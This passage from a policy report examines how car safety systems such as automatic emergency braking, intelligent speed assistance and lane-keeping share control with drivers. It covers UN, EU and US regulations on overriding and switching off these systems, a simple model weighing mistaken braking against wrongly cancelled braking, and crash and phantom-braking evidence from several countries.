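**A manufacturer chooses to fit the interlock.** If a carmaker advertises the interlock and others sell cars without one, buyers have a real choice, and their consent may be enough. Stone and Mittelstadt also hold that powers the law has already granted need no new authorisation, and companies already have wide powers to design their own products. Both arguments weaken if every manufacturer fits the same device. Neither does much to justify the overnight update, because the company is then using a new power over people who have already bought the car.

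Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, explains why such a power is objectionable even when its holder is benevolent. Maas draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they are dominated, meaning that they live under a power that does not have to answer to them. The subjects of a benevolent dictator are unfree in this sense because the dictator could always change his mind.

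Maas argues that an applicant who needs a loan depends on the bank's software, and therefore on the people who built it and chose to use it, which gives them power over her. Software that learns from data can be so hard to interpret that nobody can establish who is to blame for a bad decision. For Maas, power without accountability creates the potential for domination, and that potential is greater if the applicant has no other bank, if she badly needs the loan, or if no one at the bank has to answer for the result.

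A carmaker that can alter its customers' cars at will, with nobody to stop it, dominates them even if every update so far has been an improvement. Dependence alone is not enough to show domination, since everyone depends on bakers and plumbers without being dominated by them. Most of the argument therefore depends on accountability. Carmakers do answer to regulators and courts, but an owner who cannot read her own car's data will find it hard to hold the company to account. Maas recommends outside checks on companies and a chance for the people affected to contest design decisions while they can still be changed.

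A person can be unfree without having a master. *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the example of a wheelchair user who is allowed to vote but cannot get up the steps to the polling station. An owner with a legal right to challenge an update is in a similar position if she cannot afford the expert and lawyer she would need to do it.

**An employer imposes it on its drivers.** A delivery company owns its vans and already has the legal power to direct how its staff work, so it may not need new authority to insist on seat belts. The drivers' consent adds little justification if they would lose their jobs for refusing. Public reason provides a stronger justification here than for the public at large, because the drivers and the company share an interest in everyone getting home unhurt.

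The company's claim is weaker if the interlock is also used to show managers when each driver starts, stops and takes a break. This monitoring is a new power with a different purpose, so the authority to require seat belts does not cover it. Such use is realistic, since Doerfler and Stark found Cerence promoting a fleet service that shows managers a vehicle's route and its driver's behaviour.

An employer could also come closer than a parliament to meeting Habermas's test. A few hundred drivers can meet, try out the device and argue about what it should record. But they might not speak freely, since the people proposing the interlock can dismiss them. A union or an elected works council would make the discussion more honest, and its agreement would be better evidence of legitimacy than a signature on each driver's contract.

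## How do cars and drivers overrule each other?

Government regulations already specify much of what a car may do against its driver's wishes and how the driver may override it. The rules differ by function and by country. For example, American and European regulators disagree about whether drivers may switch off emergency braking at all.

### How emergency braking works

A car with emergency braking has a camera, a radar or both pointed at the road ahead. Software picks out vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and keeps estimating how far away each one is and how fast the gap is closing. It also has to predict whether each one will be in the car's path when the car gets there. For example, a parked car on the outside of a bend is straight ahead for a moment, but the driver is about to steer past it.

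The software then calculates the time to collision. UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), the United Nations rule for lorries and buses, defines this as the distance to the obstacle divided by the relative speed. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h is 20 metres behind another. The time to collision is 3.6 seconds if the car in front is doing 30 km/h, and 1.4 seconds if it is stationary. The calculation assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so the figure can fall quickly when the one in front brakes.

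*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires automatic braking systems in cars and vans to warn the driver in at least two of three ways, by sound, light or something the driver can feel. If the car is about to hit another car and is going too fast for the system to prevent the collision by itself, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking, provided the system can predict the collision that early. At lower speeds the regulation sets no minimum notice, and for a pedestrian the warning may come at the same moment as the braking.

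If the driver does not respond, the system brakes. Regulation 152 requires it to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², which slows the car by 18 km/h every second. Most cars can brake much harder on a dry road. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft that would bring a newer version of Regulation 152 into Australian law, states that good dry tarmac allows about 9 m/s².

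The system may release the brakes once the conditions for a collision have passed, for instance because the pedestrian has stepped back onto the pavement. The newer version also lets it ease off when the risk has decreased. Otherwise the braking continues until the car stops or the driver cancels it.

### Why nobody can ask the driver

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and 5 m/s², that is about 19 metres. The car would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds at its original speed, so the system must start braking while the time to collision is at least 1.4 seconds. This minimum is v/2a, so it doubles when the speed doubles.

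| Speed towards a stationary obstacle | Latest start when braking at 5 m/s² | Latest start when braking at 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m, or 0.8 s before impact | 4 m, or 0.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 19 m, or 1.4 s | 11 m, or 0.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 49 m, or 2.2 s | 27 m, or 1.2 s |
| 120 km/h | 111 m, or 3.3 s | 62 m, or 1.9 s |

Real brakes also take time to reach full force. The figures in a case study that American carmakers submitted to their regulator (discussed in NHTSA, 2024) imply a delay of about 0.3 seconds.

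If the car asked for permission at the last moment, 19 metres from the obstacle, it would travel another 14 metres in the second or so that a driver needs to respond. Even if the driver then agreed to the braking, the car would hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h. The car could ask a second sooner, 33 metres away, but an attentive driver may not have started braking by then, so drivers would keep getting questions about hazards they had already seen.

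The warning is the closest the system comes to consulting the driver, since a driver who brakes or steers in response has made the decision herself. But most people need slightly more than 0.8 seconds to react, so the brakes will often come on before the driver responds.

Regulation 152 lets the car brake later than the table suggests. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h must stop in time, but at 50 km/h it is allowed to hit the vehicle at up to 25 km/h, and at 60 km/h at up to 35 km/h. A system braking at 5 m/s² could wait until about one second before impact and still meet the 50 km/h requirement. The regulation allows this because, at higher speeds, a driver can often swerve round an obstacle when it is already too late to stop. A system that braked at the earliest useful moment would therefore sometimes overrule drivers who were about to steer clear.

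The 2014 text of Regulation 131 deals with the same problem by limiting how early a lorry may brake. In its tests, which start at 80 km/h, emergency braking may not begin until the time to collision has fallen to three seconds. Emergency braking for lorries means a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², and at that rate a lorry travelling at 80 km/h must start braking when the time to collision is 2.8 seconds if it is to stop before impact. A lorry that brakes at the minimum rate therefore has just enough time to stop, and can start only about 0.2 seconds earlier than it must.

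### Cancelling the braking

Both United Nations regulations give the driver the right to override the system at any time during the warning or the braking "through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing hard on the accelerator. The detailed requirement in the regulation for cars is broader, and lets the driver interrupt the system by "any positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as operating the direction indicator. A driver who signals and pulls out to overtake a slowing van has clearly seen it, so it makes sense for the system to stop intervening.

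Manufacturers choose which driver actions count as an override. They must give the list to the technical service, which tests the car before it goes on sale and attaches the list to the test report. The clause does not require them to give drivers the list, so a driver whose car brakes for no reason on a motorway may not know how to stop the braking, even if there are several ways to do it.

Under the rule, an action also counts as proof of a state of mind, an inference that was wrong in Paris. BEA-TT would stop drivers from interrupting the braking at all, but a narrower change would remove only the accelerator from the list of actions that interrupt it. People do confuse the pedals, but someone who does so is unlikely to signal by mistake as well. A driver with a lorry close behind could still cancel false braking, provided she knew how. The drawback is that most drivers would probably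 press the accelerator first.

Regulators also try to keep false activations rare, so that drivers seldom need to override anything. The 2014 rule for lorries includes a test in which the lorry drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart and must neither warn nor brake. Under the 2020 text for cars, designers are to avoid automatic braking when "the driver would not recognise an impending collision". The Australian Government draft changes this condition to situations where there is no risk of an imminent collision. The older wording made the driver's perception the standard, which is odd for a system meant mainly to catch what drivers miss. The newer wording is more sensible, but a driver who sees no danger can no longer cite the rule as support. She would need the car's data to show that there was no danger.

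The newer text also reflects the limits of the technology. The speeds it sets for collisions with pedestrians apply only if a single person is crossing at a right angle, nothing hides that person or stands close by, and the car is travelling straight. City streets rarely meet all these conditions. In other conditions, the system must keep working without an unreasonable change of strategy, but the regulation does not specify how well.

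### Switching the braking off

Regulation 152 lets manufacturers provide a way of deactivating emergency braking but does not oblige them to. If they do, four conditions apply under the 2020 text:

- switching it off takes at least two deliberate actions;
- the driver cannot do it above 10 km/h;
- a warning light stays on for as long as the system is off;
- the system comes back on every time the driver starts the car.

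The last condition explains why one of the French drivers taking legal action has to disable her car's system for every trip. Regulators evidently want drivers to repeat the decision for each journey, so that one bad experience does not leave them without the protection for years. This is reasonable for someone who switches the system off in anger, but it is a nuisance for someone who has thought the decision through because her car brakes for shadows.

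The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which makes emergency braking compulsory in new cars, sets similar conditions. Drivers must be able to override the braking, and can switch it off only by a sequence of actions. They have to switch off emergency braking and lane-keeping separately, so that annoyance with one does not lead them to disable both. They must also be able to silence the audible warnings easily without losing the function behind them. That is a good compromise for people who mind the noise more than the braking, although a driver who has silenced the chime is less likely to notice when the car acts.

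Sometimes the system switches itself off. Regulation 152 mentions off-road driving, towing and car washes, and requires emergency braking to return as soon as the reason has gone. Allowing this created a gap in the two-action rule. Drivers sometimes turn off electronic stability control, for example to get out of deep snow, and in some cars this also disables emergency braking, so a driver could lose it by pressing one button meant for something else.

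GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), a page on a website that follows vehicle regulation, records a proposal of 13 April 2026 to close the gap. Where switching off stability control also disables emergency braking, the driver would have to perform at least two deliberate actions. The proposal covers the two older versions of the regulation, and a counterpart for the newest one was due for a vote in June 2026. Drivers could still turn off emergency braking, but they would be more likely to do so intentionally. Two presses on a button labelled for stability control would not by themselves tell a driver that she is also turning off emergency braking.

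### The American standard

American regulators have decided that ordinary drivers should not be able to switch off automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the standard, FMVSS 127. Manufacturers must not provide a control that puts the braking system into a mode that doesn't meet the standard. The rule covers cars and light trucks built from September 2029, a date the agency has since proposed to postpone.

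There are a few exceptions. Police forces may have a secure switch to turn off emergency braking, because officers sometimes ram a suspect's car on purpose or drive in tight formation. Emergency braking may also turn off as a side effect when the driver selects a towing mode or the low gears of a four-wheel drive, or activates another system that would interfere with it. It must turn back on the next time the car starts, unless the driver has left the car in a low-range mode for off-road driving.

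Carmakers and their suppliers had asked for the United Nations approach, with two deliberate actions and a return to "on" at each start. City governments, an ambulance authority and road-safety groups supported the ban. The motoring organisation AAA suggested that being able to deactivate the system might make drivers more willing to accept it. NHTSA gave several reasons for refusing:

- An off switch would reduce the safety benefits of the rule, and nobody had explained what safety need a dedicated switch would serve.
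- Matching the rules of other countries is not a sufficient reason on its own.
- Emergency braking has been on sale for years, so the agency did not expect the new requirements to turn drivers against it.
- False activations are an engineering problem, which manufacturers should solve by building better systems.
- Where braking really would be dangerous, as with a trailer that has no brakes, the car should detect the situation and deactivate the system itself.

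Manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. They listed cases that automatic deactivation might miss, such as parades, support cars in cycling races and a kayak on the roof that overhangs the windscreen. Volkswagen added European data to show that drivers who have the switch rarely use it. The agency rejected the petitions in November 2024. It expected a well-designed system to detect the kayak, and replied to Volkswagen that roads and driving habits in Europe differ from those in the United States.

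NHTSA's reply to Volkswagen is rather weak. An off switch that few drivers use does little harm to safety, and NHTSA offered no evidence that Americans would use it more. The argument about engineering is stronger, because a manufacturer that can tell unhappy customers to switch the system off has less reason to improve it. But under the ban, drivers whose cars brake wrongly have to put up with it until the system improves. The ban also lets software that detects a fault reduce the braking or turn it off, as long as it lights a warning, but doesn't let a driver do the same when she notices that her car brakes at the same bridge every morning. The carmakers' trade association pointed out that a determined driver might turn off stability control to get rid of the braking, and so lose both. NHTSA answered that manufacturers decide whether the two are linked and whether to fit a switch for stability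 control at all.

The American standard neither requires manufacturers to let drivers override the braking while it is happening nor forbids it, whereas the United Nations rules guarantee that a driver can take control by a conscious action. The American ban on off switches does not seem to cover the accelerator pedal, since the agency describes the banned control as one whose sole purpose is to deactivate the system. The tests for false activation do not cover overriding either, because the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning. A manufacturer can apparently choose whether to let American drivers cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator hard, as in Europe.

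The choice matters more in the United States because the standard requires more of the brakes. A car must avoid touching a stationary vehicle at any test speed up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. Manufacturers objected that this would force their systems to intervene while the driver could still steer away. NHTSA replied that they had given no compelling evidence that false activations would increase. NHTSA leaves the timing to manufacturers, so long as the result is not clearly wrong. The standard includes two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one test the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system passes if it adds less than 0.25 g of braking, about half the minimum for a European emergency stop.

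Warnings in American cars will at least be hard to miss. Under the NHTSA standard, the warning sound must pulse six to twelve times a second and be much louder than the background noise, and the car must turn down the music while the warning sounds. A red symbol must also appear close to the driver's line of sight. The agency also addressed confusion over whether the driver or the car is supposed to brake. Some cars display the word "BRAKE" to tell the driver to brake, but drivers in a survey thought it meant the car was braking and complained that it did not stop. NHTSA made the symbol compulsory and recommended that manufacturers who add the word write it with an exclamation mark.

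### Intelligent speed assistance

Cars and drivers can share control of speed more easily, because a driver who is going too fast usually has several seconds to respond. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works out the speed limit from road signs, roadside signals, digital maps or a combination of these. It compares the limit with the car's speed, and warns the driver or limits the car's speed. ISA has been compulsory in all new cars in the European Union since July 2024.

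European law allows four kinds of speed-assistance feedback, and the manufacturer chooses among them. In the first two, the car shows a visual warning and follows it with either a sound or a vibration if the driver does not slow down. In the third, the accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot. In the fourth, the car reduces engine power so that its speed gradually falls to the limit. Because the first two only warn the driver, the degree to which "speed assistance" overrules drivers may vary greatly from car to car.

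The driver can overrule all four versions. The European Union regulation requires that the system not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. She can override the pushing pedal or the reduced power by pressing the accelerator harder, and she can ignore the warnings. This is soft protection, unlike the fixed limiters on some other vehicles.

Drivers must also be able to switch the system off, though the car may keep displaying the speed limit. As with emergency braking, ISA turns back on the next time someone starts the car.

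The law allows for some errors by the system, but requires designers to "avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions". By July 2027 the European Commission must report on how reliable and accurate speed assistance is in practice, and propose changes to the law where appropriate. The review must also consider how convenient drivers find the safety systems. This gives the public a scheduled opportunity to reconsider the rule, which is rare for a technical standard.

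### Lane-keeping and sustained assistance

European law also requires an emergency lane-keeping system, which acts when the car is leaving or about to leave its lane and a collision may be imminent. A camera tracks the lane markings or the edge of the road, and the car steers back or brakes the wheels on one side to turn itself. These systems usually don't intervene when the driver is signalling, since a driver who crosses a line with the indicator on is probably changing lanes.

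A driver overrides automatic steering by steering against it. European rules limit the force this takes to 50 newtons, the same figure used in UN Regulation No. 79 on steering equipment. That is about the effort of holding up a five-kilogram bag, which an adult can normally do with one hand. Because the driver feels the correction through the wheel, it is harder to misread than emergency braking, which gives no such direct contact, but it may startle someone who was deliberately moving over to give a cyclist room. The European regulation sets the same conditions for switching off the steering system as for emergency braking, and both systems come back on each time the car starts.

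Sustained assistance systems steer and control the car's speed continuously, but only after the driver has turned them on. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers them as "driver control assistance systems". The driver can overrule them at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating.

Here the car also monitors the driver. Under Regulation 171 it must check that she is paying attention, and if she looks away for too long, it warns her to watch the road or hold the wheel. The warnings become more insistent if she ignores them, and if she still does not respond, the car stops. If she has fainted, this may save her life and other people's. A driver who is awake can cancel the stop by taking hold of the wheel, so the system overrides her only while she does nothing.

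### The rules side by side

| Function | Who acts first | How the driver overrides it | Can the driver switch it off? | When it comes back on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking in cars, UN and EU rules | The car, with a warning beforehand if there is time | By a deliberate action such as steering, signalling or pressing the accelerator hard | Yes, if the manufacturer provides a control; at least two actions, and not above 10 km/h | At the next start |
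| Emergency braking in cars, US standard | The car, with a warning | As the manufacturer decides; the standard guarantees no method | No, except in police vehicles or as a side effect of modes such as towing | At the next start, except in a low-range off-road mode |
| Intelligent speed assistance, EU | The driver, by exceeding the limit | By pressing the accelerator harder or ignoring the warning | Yes | At the next start |
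| Emergency lane-keeping, EU | The car, when it is leaving its lane | By steering against it, with at most 50 newtons | Yes, by a sequence of actions | At the next start |
| Sustained assistance, UN Regulation 171 | The driver, by turning it on | By steering, braking or accelerating | Yes, at any time | When the driver turns it on again |

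## Is driving safer when the driver can override the car?

European rules guarantee drivers a way to cancel an emergency stop, while American rules leave this to the manufacturer. Neither approach is obviously safer. A driver who can override the car may cancel braking that somebody needed, as the driver in Paris did, but without an override the driver may have to sit through a needless stop on a motorway with traffic coming up behind. Reducing one of these errors usually makes the other more common, so which approach is safer depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it does.

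### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a car has just begun to brake by itself. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. The driver overrides the braking with probability a if it is mistaken and with probability b if it is needed. Let F be the harm when mistaken braking continues, and H the harm when the driver cancels needed braking. For simplicity, assume that the other two outcomes (the car brakes for a real danger, or the driver cancels mistaken braking in time) do no harm.

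Without an override, only the mistaken interventions do harm, and the expected harm is (1−p)F. With an override, it is (1−p)(1−a)F + pbH. Allowing the override therefore lowers the expected harm when

(1−p)aF > pbH.

The left side is the harm that drivers prevent by rightly cancelling, and the right side is the harm they cause by wrongly cancelling.

Suppose, for illustration, that drivers cancel half of the mistaken interventions (a = 0.5) and one in twenty of the needed ones (b = 0.05), and that F is 5 and H is 100. The override then helps only when p is below one third, which means the car is wrong more than twice as often as it is right. When p is above one third, the override makes things worse, even though these drivers are ten times as likely to cancel a mistaken intervention as a needed one.

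If 90 of a car's 100 interventions are needed, the 10 mistaken ones do 50 units of harm when drivers cannot override them. When drivers can override, they cancel half of the mistaken interventions, which prevents 25 units of harm, but on average they also cancel 4.5 of the needed ones, which adds 450. Total harm rises from 50 units to 475. If only 20 of the 100 interventions are needed, allowing overrides reduces total harm from 400 units to 300.

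The break-even value of p is aF/(aF + bH), and it varies widely with the circumstances. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | a | b | F | H | Override helps if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 100 | 33% |
| Slow city street, where a needless stop does little harm | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| Motorway with a lorry close behind | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 100 | 83% |
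| The accelerator no longer cancels the braking, but steering and signalling do | 0.4 | 0.01 | 5 | 100 | 67% |

The second row resembles the Paris crash and the third resembles what Joanna Peyrache says happened to her near Lyon, which helps explain why the two cases seem to call for opposite rules. The last row shows what happens when the driver can no longer cancel with the accelerator but can still cancel in the other ways. On these figures, b falls more than a, and the override becomes worth having in a wider range of cars.

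The value of p is easy to misjudge because real emergencies are so rare that even an excellent detector can be wrong about half the time when it acts. A million traffic situations might include ten real emergencies. Software that catches nine of them, and brakes wrongly in only one of every 100,000 harmless situations, would make about ten mistaken interventions and nine needed ones, so its p would be just under a half.

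### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that drivers may switch the system off. Suppose some owners of the car that is right nine times out of ten deactivate its braking because they cannot overrule it. Their cars would no longer brake automatically for the 90 real dangers, which on the model's harsh assumptions would cause 9,000 units of harm. If only 5% of owners did this, the average harm would rise from 50 to almost 500 units, slightly more than with the override. Strict protection is safer in this example only if nearly everyone leaves it on. The American ban on off switches prevents the harm from deactivation, but not the mistaken stops.

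Drivers also change their habits. A driver who trusts the automatic brakes may follow other cars more closely, which creates more real dangers. A driver who has had several false alarms may learn to press the accelerator as soon as the car slows, and will then also cancel needed braking more often. In both cases a, b and p shift after the rule takes effect, so earlier figures may no longer be accurate.

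The model also counts every cancelled intervention as a mistake if the danger was real, even when the driver avoids the crash another way, such as by steering round a stationary van. It adds all harm into one total, which doesn't show who suffers it. The people in the car behind bear much of F, and a pedestrian in front may bear all of H.

### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

Nobody has measured all five quantities for any real car. Researchers know most about the crashes that emergency braking prevents. The largest study of these comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers voluntarily share data with the American regulator. According to Automotive Dive, the researchers linked data on 98 million vehicles, from 168 models built between 2015 and 2023, to police reports of 21.1 million crashes in 16 states. They analyzed the roughly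 2.1 million crashes that were relevant to a crash-avoidance system.

CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* reports that emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% among cars from model years 2015 to 2017. PARTS put the reduction at 52% for model years 2021 to 2023. Nine carmakers supplied the data and had an interest in a good result, but the IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, had estimated a similar reduction of 50%. Its estimate for crashes with pedestrians was much lower, at 25 to 27%.

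Many rear-end crashes damage only the vehicles, so halving the number of crashes need not halve the number of deaths. A report published by Transport for NSW, the transport agency of New South Wales, estimated the effect on injuries. In the kinds of crash that emergency braking most directly targets, the risk of fatal and serious injury was 27% lower for car models with the system, and the risk of minor injury was 19% lower. These estimates are older than the PARTS ones and come from a different country's cars.

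The Australian researchers used a method called induced exposure. Police records show how many cars crashed but not how far they were driven, and people who buy cars with more safety equipment may drive differently. So the researchers compared crashes the system could have prevented with crashes it could not have affected, and used the second group to estimate how much the cars were driven. But if the second group includes cars hit from behind, any of those crashes caused by the system's needless braking enlarge the group and make the system look more effective than it is.

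These studies are strong evidence for fitting cars with emergency braking, and they suggest that H is large. They provide much less evidence about whether drivers should be able to override the braking. Many of the cars studied probably let the driver cancel it, so the figures measure the benefit of a system that drivers can override. They don't show how much more drivers would gain if they couldn't override it.

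### When the driver stops the car from braking

The most direct evidence on that question comes from Finland, where investigators study every fatal crash. The Finnish Crash Data Institute's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) covers 75 fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 involving cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB). The system began to brake in only 2 of them. In 8 others, the driver's actions prevented it from braking.

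The count of eight against two is weaker evidence for hard protection than it seems, because it includes only crashes in which somebody died. It leaves out cases where the brakes worked and everyone survived, and cases where they prevented the crash altogether. Even a very small b could produce eight deaths in six years. The summary figures also do not separate drivers who deliberately overrode the car from drivers who were accelerating or steering at the time.

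Most of the remaining crashes had nothing to do with overriding. In ten, the car lacked a necessary function, such as detecting crossing traffic (seven crashes) or large animals (two). In six, it was going too fast for the system or met an object the system was not designed to recognise. In another fourteen, an oncoming vehicle that the system could not detect hit the car, which was not at fault. Better detection would have helped in more of these crashes than a stricter rule on overriding.

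Another Finnish study, *The most difficult at-fault fatal crashes to avoid with current active safety technology*, reached a similar view after examining which crashes would happen even in well-equipped cars. It found that current systems would have the most difficulty preventing crashes that involved suicide, bad weather and road conditions, or drivers who kept actively steering or accelerating until the crash. These "unavoidable" crashes came to about 0.8 per billion kilometres, only 20 to 27% below the actual rate for cars with electronic stability control. The study assumed that drivers would have no trouble using or accepting the systems, so the real gain would presumably be smaller.

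Crash investigations will also tend to make overrides look worse than they are. Wrongly cancelling the braking may cause a crash that experts then examine, but nobody records the times a driver was right to cancel it and drove on safely.

### How often the car is wrong

To find out how often drivers have reason to cancel automatic braking, researchers would have to sort real interventions into needed and mistaken ones. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) explains why this is difficult. In a simulation, engineers can run the same scene with and without the braking and see whether the cars collide. With data recorded on real roads, they often replay the sensor readings through the software to see when it would have braked. But the recording shows only what did happen, so if the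 driver braked or swerved and there was no collision, it is hard to tell whether there would have been one otherwise.

In France, most of the evidence so far consists of drivers' reports. Marie-Christine Pereira, one of the eleven people who have filed a complaint, was driving a 2020 Ford Focus at about 100 km/h with her children in the car when, she says, it stopped abruptly and veered towards the safety barrier. Her fifteen-year-old son grabbed the wheel. Lionel Cohen told the same newspaper that his new Cupra Formentor had made two full stops on the motorway within about a week, and that he could not steer during the first. He said that a lorry behind him shielded him from the traffic, and that no fault data was found in the car afterwards. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* also mentions a Facebook group about the problem with about 3,000 members.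 If these accounts are accurate, a legal right to override the braking is of little use to a driver who is startled or cannot move the wheel, and *a* may be well below the one half in the example.

The accounts cannot establish p, because nobody knows how many times the same cars braked correctly. Drivers whose brakes prevented a crash do not join a group to report it, and may not have noticed. Since August 2025, the French authority that monitors vehicles on the market has been investigating software faults, badly calibrated sensors and the effect of weather on sensor signals, according to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*. The authority's online questionnaire also asks drivers whether a garage has recalibrated the sensors. This work should help to identify models with a recurring fault, but not how often an average car goes wrong. In *Dysfonctionnement des systèmes d'assistance avancée à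 la conduite*, a written question to the transport minister, the deputy Pierre Cordier (2025) asked for an independent body to test any car in realistic traffic, and a database in which investigators could compare drivers' cases. These would come closer to what is needed to establish p.

American investigators have had more reports to work with, more than 1,600 complaints according to a question at the Assemblée nationale. NHTSA closed its inquiry into Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, which in the model's terms is a finding about F. Cars can brake for no reason quite often without hurting many people, if they slow only briefly or the driver behind has left enough room. The finding is reassuring about injuries, but it doesn't mean that the cars were usually right to brake.

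### The United Nations working party

France raised the problem at the United Nations in September 2025. UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records the discussion in the working party on automated vehicles, which drafts the braking rules. The French representative cited both the fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports of false braking. These are awkward to combine in one argument because they support opposite changes to the rules on cancelling.

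The carmakers' international association, OICA, replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. It also questioned whether the braking rules were the main cause of a crash in which a car reached 140 km/h in a city. BEA-TT largely agrees with that doubt, since it named the driver's confusion of the pedals as the main cause. Pressing the accelerator helps a driver who knows it suppresses unwanted braking and has the presence of mind to do it. But a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can suppress needed braking by accident, as happened in this crash.

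Germany also made a submission at the same session, but it was about braking that comes too seldom. According to UNECE's *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), German federal researchers wanted the working party to look at pedestrians at night, cyclists and others in a vehicle's blind spot, and how emergency braking should work with systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. The last item could matter a good deal for overrides, because a car that could recognise a mistaken press on the accelerator could ignore it and still obey a deliberate one.

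Canada also had evidence of missed dangers. According to UNECE's *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the Canadian representative said in January that cars performed worse when testers departed from the official procedure, for instance by changing the colour of the pedestrian's clothes. Blue trousers and a black shirt gave the best results. This suggests that some manufacturers have tuned their systems closely to the test dummy. Broader tests would discourage that, but OICA's representative warned that they could also lead to more false positives. The warning is self-interested, but it is correct, at least for a given set of sensors, because software that has to react to fainter signs of a pedestrian will also react to more shadows.

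The working party set up a new group to deal with both problems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026) sets out the group's task, which includes performance requirements for braking for pedestrians at night, avoiding collisions at higher speeds, and studying whether false activation can feasibly be avoided in light vehicles. The group plans nine meetings and is due to deliver a revised regulation in September 2028. It has promised only a feasibility study on false activation, so the revised regulation may not set a strict limit.

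### Speed assistance

Drivers usually override speed assistance for a different reason than they override emergency braking. They mostly cancel emergency braking because they think the car has made a mistake, but a driver who overrides a speed limiter may well accept that the car has the right limit and want to exceed it.

Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver*, analysed British field trials in which 79 people drove cars with a system that held them to the speed limit unless they overrode it. The trials ran between 2004 and 2006. Each lasted six months, with the system active for the middle four, so the researchers could compare the same drivers with and without it. Normally, driving speeds form a bell curve with a tail well above the limit. With the system on, much of that tail disappeared and speeds bunched up towards the limit.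 Speeds also varied less, which generally makes traffic safer.

The cars logged every override, so Lai and Carsten could see where drivers did not want the help. Drivers tended to override the system on the roads where it was perhaps needed most. In the model's terms, b was highest where H was high. This counts against the idea that drivers use an override mainly to correct the machine. Even so, the overridable system greatly reduced excessive speeding compared with having no system. Whether a limiter that nobody could override would have done better depends on how accurate it was and whether people would have put up with it. The trials involved volunteers in specially equipped cars, and ordinary buyers who never asked for the system may override it more.

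Today's cars have a serious problem identifying speed limits accurately. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) reports on road tests of three vehicles by Thatcham, the British motor insurers' research centre. European approval tests measure the share of the distance driven for which the car has the right limit, whereas Thatcham measured how often the car was right when the limit changed.

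| Vehicle | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst of the three | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a car drives 20 km, the speed limit changes ten times, and the car displays the old limit for 200 metres after each change. The display is right for 90% of the distance but late at every change. Drivers notice the changes because that is when they look at the sign and then at the dashboard.

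Thatcham also found cars displaying limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which legally exists on British roads. If the speed reading also controls adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front, such an error could make the car brake or accelerate unexpectedly. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, recommends that manufacturers filter out any limit the country does not use. This would be easy to do, but it would not help when the car reads a real limit from the wrong sign.

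Three cars are too few to represent the market, and Thatcham has not shown that the errors caused any crashes. Still, the figures weaken the case for a speed limiter that drivers cannot override. A system that is wrong at a quarter of speed limit changes would regularly hold cars to the wrong speed, and some of those errors would be dangerous, especially on a motorway. Drivers have several seconds to correct a wrong limit, which they don't have with a wrong emergency stop, so *a* should be fairly high.

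### Who switches the systems off

Deactivations are easier to count than overrides because anyone can check a car's settings. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) checked cars for the IIHS that owners had brought to American dealerships for service. Systems that warn of a frontal crash or brake to prevent one were on in 93% of the cars that had them, compared with only 51% for systems that warn drivers leaving their lane or steer them back.

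The difference is probably because lane systems annoy drivers more. An emergency brake may not act for years, whereas a lane system reacts when a driver cuts a corner or moves over for a cyclist, perhaps several times a day. The same institute's later checks, published in 2023, found lane systems switched on in nearly nine out of ten cars. Manufacturers had improved the systems in the meantime, and many had replaced beeps with gentler signals, so drivers' willingness to leave a system on seems to depend a good deal on its design.

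A check at a dealership shows the setting on one day, but not why the owner chose it. It would also be less useful in Europe, where the systems turn back on at every start, so an owner who silences the speed warning before every trip would still bring in a car with the warning on. Researchers there need records of what drivers do during journeys to measure deactivation. Volkswagen evidently has such data for emergency braking and used it to tell NHTSA that European drivers seldom switch it off. That fits the 93% in the American survey. Both suggest that most people tolerate emergency braking as it is, but they don't show that people would tolerate a version that braked earlier or that nobody could cancel.

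### Annoying warnings and unexpected stops

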